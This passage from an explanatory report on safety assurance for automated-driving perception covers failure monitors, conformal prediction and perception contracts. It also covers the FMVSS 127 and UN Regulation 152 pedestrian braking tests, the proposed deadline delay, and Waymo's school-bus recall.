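To give earlier warning, Yatbaz and colleagues trained versions of their monitor to predict misses in later frames. The monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as those in the current frame, and at 2.5 seconds its AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. Part of this performance may come from misses that had already begun and simply continued.

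False alarms limit how strongly the car can respond. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of frames raises six false alarms a minute, and none of the three monitors in the table comes close to that rate while catching nearly all misses. Aslam and colleagues propose a milder response, switching to a backup detector when the scene is unfamiliar, but they have tested only the emergency stop.

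### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers large enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate. It works with any trained network and does not change it. Suppose that a camera system estimates how far away pedestrians are and sometimes places them too far away. The developer then takes these steps:

1. Collect n pedestrians who were not in the training data, and measure their true distances.
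2. For each one, record how much the system overestimated the distance. This is the score.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a tolerable error rate α, and take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Subtract that score from every distance the system estimates on the road.

The car then assumes that a pedestrian could be as close as the corrected distance. The prediction set is every distance from there outwards, and the guarantee is

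P(truth in prediction set) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new pedestrian from the same source as the calibration cases is equally likely to have any rank among their scores. The chance that the new score is no higher than the chosen one is therefore at least 1 − α. The only condition is that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the guarantee doesn't depend on knowing how the network works internally.

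With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.01, the developer uses the 990th score, which might be 1.8 metres. With α = 0.001, the developer uses the 999th and largest score, which might be 6 metres, so the single worst case sets the margin for everyone. A smaller α would require a 1,000th score, which does not exist, so the prediction set would have to include every possible distance. The smallest useful α is therefore 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. The earlier worked example allowed one dangerous miss in 200,000 encounters. Guaranteeing that rate with this method would take at least 199,999 calibration encounters.

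The rate of 0.001 is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, and an unlucky set makes the margin too small. For the set actually collected, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is at most 0.003, the same as the 3/n limit from testing.

Conditions are again easier in factories. The system in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* predicts sets of positions where a worker's joints could be and calibrates them to 99.99%, which requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. The sets' median volume was 7.6 times smaller than that of sets based on the constant walking speed in ISO 13855, which would let a robot work closer to people. In simulated trials, the system kept dangerous failures below one per million hours, but a version that assumed normally distributed errors instead of calibrating its sets did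 not.

### People without a box

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) apply the method to a detector's confidence threshold, box sizes and class labels. They calibrate the sizes by adding a margin to every box so that it covers the whole object at the chosen rate.

Enlarging the detection boxes does not help people the detector misses. Suppose the enlarged boxes cover 95% of the people the detector finds, but the detector finds only 80% of those present. The boxes then cover 76% of the people present, although the developer can truthfully report 95% coverage of detections. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, point out that some published methods have this gap.

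To close it, a method has to count misses directly. Conformal risk control does this by calibrating the confidence threshold. For each calibration image, the developer works out what fraction of the people the detector misses at a given threshold, then chooses the highest threshold for which

(sum of the miss fractions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everyone in the next image. With 999 images and α = 0.2, the miss fractions may add up to at most 199.

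The result depends on what counts as a miss. Andéol and colleagues' threshold step checks only that there are at least as many boxes as objects, so a box around a statue can offset a missed person in the count. The next step has to enlarge boxes until they cover that person. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) is stricter and counts an object as safe only if a box of the right class covers enough of it.

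*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) treats a missing prediction as an infinite error. Suppose that ten of 999 calibration cases have no prediction. The 990th smallest error, which sets the bound for a 99% guarantee, is then infinite, so the car must assume that the object could be anywhere. This is mathematically correct, but the car could not move, so calibration cannot make up for a detector that misses too many people.

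Taylor and colleagues measured the trade-offs of such a guarantee on real driving images. They left a standard camera detector unchanged and calibrated its threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of people, two-wheelers and other vehicles.

| Images used for calibration | Test images | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bad-weather types together | Fog | 25.1% | Not reported |
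| Each bad-weather type separately | The same type | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| Clear days | Night | 28% to 36% | Not reported |
| Each night-time condition separately | The same condition | Within the 20% limit | 43 to 117 |

With a confidence threshold calibrated on clear days, the miss rate exceeded the 20% limit at night. Separate calibration brought it back within the limit but produced up to 117 false alarms in a single image, too many for any planner to use. Between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box even at a confidence threshold of 0.001, so no choice of threshold can guarantee a miss rate below that range. Many of these objects may have been small or far away, and a car would have further chances to detect them. Even so, a limit of 20% per image is far less strict than one dangerous miss in 200,000 encounters.

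The same paper proposes letting developers choose how many false alarms, λ, they would accept to avoid one miss. The software keeps a box if the estimated probability that it contains a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% when λ = 10. This makes the trade-off explicit, but it relies on accurate estimates. In fog, 17% of the boxes close to that cut-off contained real objects, nearly twice the estimated share, so the software was discarding boxes it should have kept.

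Developers can calibrate a monitor's alarm threshold in the same way. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this to limit how often a camera-based fire alarm fails to sound. For a car, the method could guarantee that a monitor flags 95% of frames with a miss, on average and under the same conditions. Calibration would not make the monitor better at telling those frames from the rest, so Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor would still flag about three quarters of the frames without a miss.

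### New conditions and small groups

The guarantee holds on average over cases like those in the calibration data. Andéol and colleagues note that the method can still fail on an unusual image, and that earlier work proved no method can guarantee the rate for each individual case without further assumptions.

Driving often breaks the exchangeability condition. Fog can last for hours, so the next thousand images may all come from conditions that were rare in the calibration data. Adding a penalty for how different the new data are can extend the guarantee to changed conditions, but Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows the size of this penalty in practice. Frames recorded as a vehicle approaches a pedestrian are also not independent, so *Predictive Semantic Safety* treats each object's complete trajectory as one case.

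An average guarantee, like an overall miss rate, can hide frequent failures in a small group. Group-wise calibration fixes this by giving each group its own calibration set and threshold. Each group then needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 999 at α = 0.001. If children make up 3% of the people in ordinary street recordings, developers must label about 33,000 people to find 999 children. For wheelchair users, at one person in 1,000, they must label about a million. A separate guarantee for each group in daylight, darkness, rain and fog requires 999 cases for every combination of group and condition.

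The car also needs a way to select the right threshold. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from camera images, but their software could not reliably detect fog. Age is harder, because the software has to keep or discard a faint detection before it can tell whether the person is a child. The safe choice is to use the lowest group threshold for everyone, but this brings back the false alarms.

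### Perception contracts

A perception contract starts from the controller, the software that brakes and steers, and states how accurate perception must be for the controller to keep the car safe. For every true situation x, the contract M(x) lists the perception outputs that are acceptable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, set out two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in situation x, the real perception system always produces an output in M(x).
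- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any output in M(x), the vehicle stays safe.

Suppose that a car travelling at 25 mph needs 12.6 metres to stop, and that its perception system never overestimates the distance to a pedestrian by more than 3 metres. A controller that brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 15.6 metres will always stop the car in time, because the estimate can be no higher than that when the pedestrian is 12.6 metres away. Engineers can prove this from the car's physics and the assumed error limit, without analysing the neural network.

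The proof says nothing about whether the 3-metre limit holds. Engineers usually support it by sampling. Li, Yang and colleagues compare the system's output with the contract in n sampled situations. If a share p̂ of the samples conform, then with 95% confidence the true share is at least

p̂ − √(ln 20 / 2n).

If all 10,000 samples conform, this formula gives 98.8%. The rule of three gives 99.97% for the same samples, but this formula also works when some samples fail. Both apply only to situations like those sampled.

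Testers can at least use the contract to see which errors matter and where. Li, Yang and colleagues studied an aircraft that lands itself by camera and a drone that flies through gates. Their algorithm narrows the range of conditions until the proof succeeds or the algorithm finds a case where the system fails. It found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe. For a car, the same procedure could help define the operational design domain (ODD).

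On the road, a vehicle has only its perception system's output to act on. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) therefore uses an inverse perception contract, which maps each output to a set of true situations that could have produced it. A small drone using these sets landed safely on a pad, while a version without them failed.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to simulated cars that follow another vehicle and keep to their lane. The controller acts on the most dangerous situation in the set of possible situations. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe, provided that the set always contains the actual situation.

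Miao and colleagues tried 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them, but with real camera networks it crashed or left its lane in 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish. In the other 12, the true situation had at some point fallen outside the set, so the theorem no longer applied. On separate test data, the set contained the truth 91.2% of the time. The researchers expect any method that learns the sets from data to have the same problem.

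*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) pairs a safety proof that assumes a certain level of accuracy with a statistical check on whether that accuracy holds.

Missed people are especially hard to cover in a contract, because a 3-metre limit on distance error cannot apply without a distance estimate. In the emergency braking system studied in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), the car does not brake if it fails to detect the obstacle, so the analysis gives each miss a probability and calculates the chance of a collision. A contract for pedestrians would have to limit how long the detector can miss someone within stopping distance, which requires the same evidence as the detector requirement in the earlier worked example.

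## What regulators and crash tests require

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires new cars and light trucks in the US to have automatic emergency braking that responds to pedestrians as well as to vehicles ahead. The car must stop for a dummy on a test track, but US law does not limit how often its detector may miss people. NHTSA issued the rule in 2024 with a compliance date of 1 September 2029, which it now proposes to postpone.

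The car maker FCA had suggested judging perception separately, by when the system issues its warning or its command to brake. NHTSA explains in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the document that adopted the rule, that it refused because its aim is to prevent crashes, which depends on the whole system. The Tempe crash supports this choice, since Uber's software detected Herzberg and the car still hit her. However, strong brakes can compensate for late detection, so a pass is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on someone unlike the dummy.

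### The US braking tests

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the car to warn the driver and avoid any contact with the dummy in each pedestrian test. The car approaches at a steady speed, and nobody touches the brake. All the speed ranges start at 10 km/h.

| What the dummy does | Dummy | Car's highest speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks in from the right, towards the near edge of the car's front | Adult | 60 km/h (37 mph) | Day |
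| Walks in from the right, towards the middle of the front | Adult | 60 km/h (37 mph) | Day and dark |
| Runs in from the left at 8 km/h | Adult | 60 km/h (37 mph) | Day |
| Walks out from behind two parked cars | Child | 50 km/h (31 mph) | Day |
| Stands in the road with its back to the car | Adult | 55 km/h (34 mph) | Day and dark |
| Walks along the road, away from the car | Adult | 65 km/h (40 mph) | Day and dark |

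In NHTSA's tests, "dark" means at most 0.2 lux and "day" means at least 2,000 lux. Testers run each dark test with low beams and again with high beams. NHTSA does not test between these light levels, where most lit streets at night fall, including the 10 and 20 lux crosswalks in Kidd and Spivey's mannequin experiment. It also does not test in rain or fog, or when the car is driving towards or away from a low sun. The rule requires pedestrian braking to work at up to 73 km/h (45 mph), but only under the same conditions as the tests. It therefore does not cover the glare, fog and dust in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating.

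A car could pass every test and still fail to prevent a crash like the one in Tempe. The dummy crosses from the left, as Herzberg did, only in daylight and when the car is traveling at 37 mph or less, and the dummy never pushes a bicycle.

The child test is also easier than it sounds. The parked cars stand at least 2.2 metres from the middle of the test car's path, and the child walks at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s). At the minimum distance, the child emerges about 1.6 seconds before the car would hit it. A car travelling at 50 km/h is then 22 metres away and can stop in 18 metres, using the earlier values for an automated emergency stop. If the child ran at 3 m/s instead, the car would be only 10 metres away at that moment and would hit the child at about 40 km/h.

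The table contains 12 combinations of scenario and light, counting low and high beams separately. NHTSA can choose any speed within each range, and a single contact is a failure. Passing shows that a car can avoid the dummy but not how reliably, because a car that got through one run of each combination without contact could still have a failure rate as high as 22%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

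Two further tests check for false alarms. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks in one, and between two parked cars in the other. Automatic braking must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration in either test. The tests cover only two of the many harmless scenes that might trigger the brakes.

The rule also requires a form of degradation detection. The system must monitor itself for malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and light a dashboard warning if it can no longer meet the standard. The braking tests do not check this function because testers clean the sensors before every run. The changes NHTSA proposed in November 2026 would add a procedure to verify it.

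US carmakers certify for themselves that a car meets the standard, and do not need approval before selling it. They must exercise due care in certifying, but they do not have to use NHTSA's tests. NHTSA can then test cars itself.

### Who the dummies represent

The adult dummy is the size of an average man, and the child dummy is the size of a six- or seven-year-old. Both wear a long-sleeved black shirt, long blue trousers and black shoes. Their legs swing as they move, because moving legs give a distinctive radar signal, but their arms stay still. They reflect radar roughly as a person would, but give off no body heat. Neither crouches, lies down or carries anything.

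NHTSA specifies a range of skin colours from very light to very dark, so its testers could use dummies of different complexions, but it does not require anyone to compare the results. FMVSS 127 also does not require separate results for disabled people, or for any age group beyond the one child dummy, which testers never use in the dark. UN Regulation 152, the international counterpart described below, does not require results by skin tone or disability.

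Several groups asked NHTSA to test with a wider range of dummies. The American Foundation for the Blind wanted dummies that better represent women, short adults and people with disabilities, and other commenters proposed dummies with wheelchairs, walkers or canes. Consumer and safety groups wanted a small adult female dummy, and the child dummy in every scenario. NHTSA answered that it knew of no standard for a small female dummy and that dummies with mobility aids needed more research. It cited the IIHS, which had said there was no evidence that current systems were tuned only to the male dummy.

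Luminar, a lidar maker, objected to the rule's use of a single outfit, and NHTSA replied that it did not know enough to specify another one objectively. Using only one outfit is a weak point in the rule, because the outfit strongly affected whether cars braked in Kidd and Spivey's experiment. A second outfit would be much easier to standardise than a wheelchair dummy.

NHTSA separately publishes consumer ratings for pedestrian protection. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from ten makers met the criteria. These ratings concern how severely the front of a car injures someone it hits, so they are not evidence of how well the car detects people.

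### The disputed deadline

When NHTSA adopted the rule, it considered the technology mature enough to require and estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year, counting vehicle occupants as well as pedestrians. By November 2026 it had become less confident. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests had found that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

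That announcement describes a proposal, despite its title. The proposal would move the date for large makers to 1 September 2031 and for small ones to 2032. The public has 60 days to comment once it appears in the Federal Register. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final version. In January 2025, the makers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

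Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the postponement "an unnecessary delay". The group also found the decision hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. The collisions in AAA's night tests at only 25 mph make NHTSA's account of the technology plausible, but they are also an argument for a firm deadline. By the agency's estimate, a two-year delay could lead to more than 700 additional deaths, though fewer if many cars meet the standard early.

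IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 companies that joined the voluntary commitment have now fitted emergency braking to nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The commitment covered low-speed braking for vehicles ahead, so it set no standard for detecting pedestrians.

### European, UN and British rules

The European Union has required emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists on all new cars since July 2026. The technical requirements come from UN Regulation 152, which many countries outside the EU also apply. An approval authority must accept the results of track tests before the maker can sell the model. The pedestrian tests take place in daylight at up to 60 km/h, and at the higher speeds the car only has to slow down by a set amount before impact. FMVSS 127 is stricter about both lighting and braking, but it is not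 yet in force for new cars.

The two rules also differ in how much driving they allow before the test. UN Regulation 152 lets a manufacturer have the car driven for up to 100 kilometres so that its sensors can initialise. Volkswagen, Porsche and Bosch asked NHTSA to allow the same. NHTSA allows one minute, because people expect safety systems to work as soon as they start driving.

Emergency braking only backs up a driver. For vehicles that drive themselves, regulators ask for a broader argument as well as tests.

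| Rule | Scope | Evidence required before sale or use |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Emergency braking in the US | The maker's own certification |
| UN Regulation 152 | Emergency braking in the EU and elsewhere | Track tests |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Documents that amount to a safety case, an audit of the maker's safety management, and tests |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | An assessment against national safety principles, with details left to secondary legislation |

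EU Regulation 2022/1426 gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 mph. No company could drive that far before getting permission to operate, so approval has to rest mainly on the safety case. A UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in January 2026 that takes a similar approach, combining a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring after release.

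Britain's Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, but it is not a number testers can measure against. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and set the second half of 2027 as its target for the full scheme.

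Britain has also produced the most direct proposal on unequal detection. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that companies submit an equality impact assessment with their safety case. Companies would then have to consider whether their vehicles might disadvantage some groups. The Act does not require miss rates for children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin.

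### What happened to the Tempe recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require every company testing an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. It also recommended that NHTSA evaluate these reports, including how each company monitored its vehicle operators. It asked Arizona to require testing applications that include a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit. The NTSB cannot order these changes.

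NHTSA had invited companies to publish self-assessments since 2017, and it kept this voluntary after the recommendations. In January 2025 it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme that would include independent assessment.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require safety reports and evaluate them, and the evaluation was as important as the requirement. Uber could have written in a mandatory report that an operator was ready to take over if the software failed. Someone outside the company would have had to ask what evidence showed that a lone operator would stay attentive, and what replaced the Volvo braking system that Uber had switched off.

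### Crash reports, recalls and Waymo's school-bus fix

Because US regulators review so little before release, they rely heavily on finding problems afterwards. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system or driver-assistance system is in use. If an investigation finds a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall the affected vehicles. Software defects are usually fixed with an update.

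Crash reports do not cover dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, a signal that children may be crossing. No collisions resulted. The incidents became known through police citations, school districts and Waymo's own monitoring.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus then determined that they were blocking it and drove on. The detector had not missed anyone, but a change to one part of the software had made an older feature dangerous. A new version therefore needs its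 own evidence even when most of the code stays the same.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The recall report states that the update followed "successful validation" but does not give the number of test encounters or the failure rate. Waymo said it believed the new software performed better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. In an email to Waymo, NHTSA asked whether the company would stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off, as the district had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

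The incidents continued into 2026. The NTSB is investigating several in Austin, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the reported incidents happened after the company said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

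The fix may still have had an effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen by about 75%. The number of cars and how closely people watched them may also have changed. But the incidents do show that the cars still sometimes passed stopped school buses after the fix. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the original defect remained or there was another cause.

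To settle the question, Waymo would need to count encounters with stopped school buses as well as violations. If the old software failed to stop in one encounter in 100, Waymo would need about 300 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the new version was better, and about 3,000 to show a tenfold improvement. Waymo could collect many of these on a closed course with a real bus, varying the traffic and the car's position, and then check the result against encounters on the road.

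Waymo's overall safety record cannot replace such a test. When it announced the recall, Waymo said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Encounters with school buses make up a tiny share of its driving, so that figure would hardly change even if the fix failed.

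### Flexible rules and independent review

Makers argue that detailed tests can suit one design and penalise another. Zoox told NHTSA that, depending on the road markings, an automated driving system might steer around the dummy instead of stopping in its lane. That could be the safest response on a real road, but the test is designed for a car that drives straight ahead and brakes. Fixed tests can also favour a system tuned to a particular dummy, and they take years to change. A safety case lets a company choose its own design and explain why it is safe.

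Flexibility also lets the company choose which evidence to present. Critics therefore want an independent reviewer to examine that evidence before the vehicle is released. The reviewer could ask for the miss rate among children at night, or for the number of bus encounters behind a "successful validation", without waiting for NHTSA to write a new test. Regulators can combine the two approaches, using a short list of compulsory tests for every car and an independently reviewed safety case for the many situations the tests leave out.

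A reviewer still depends on what the company discloses, as the Cruise case showed. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a criminal offence to withhold safety information about a self-driving vehicle or to give false information. It also provides for government inspectors who can investigate incidents themselves.
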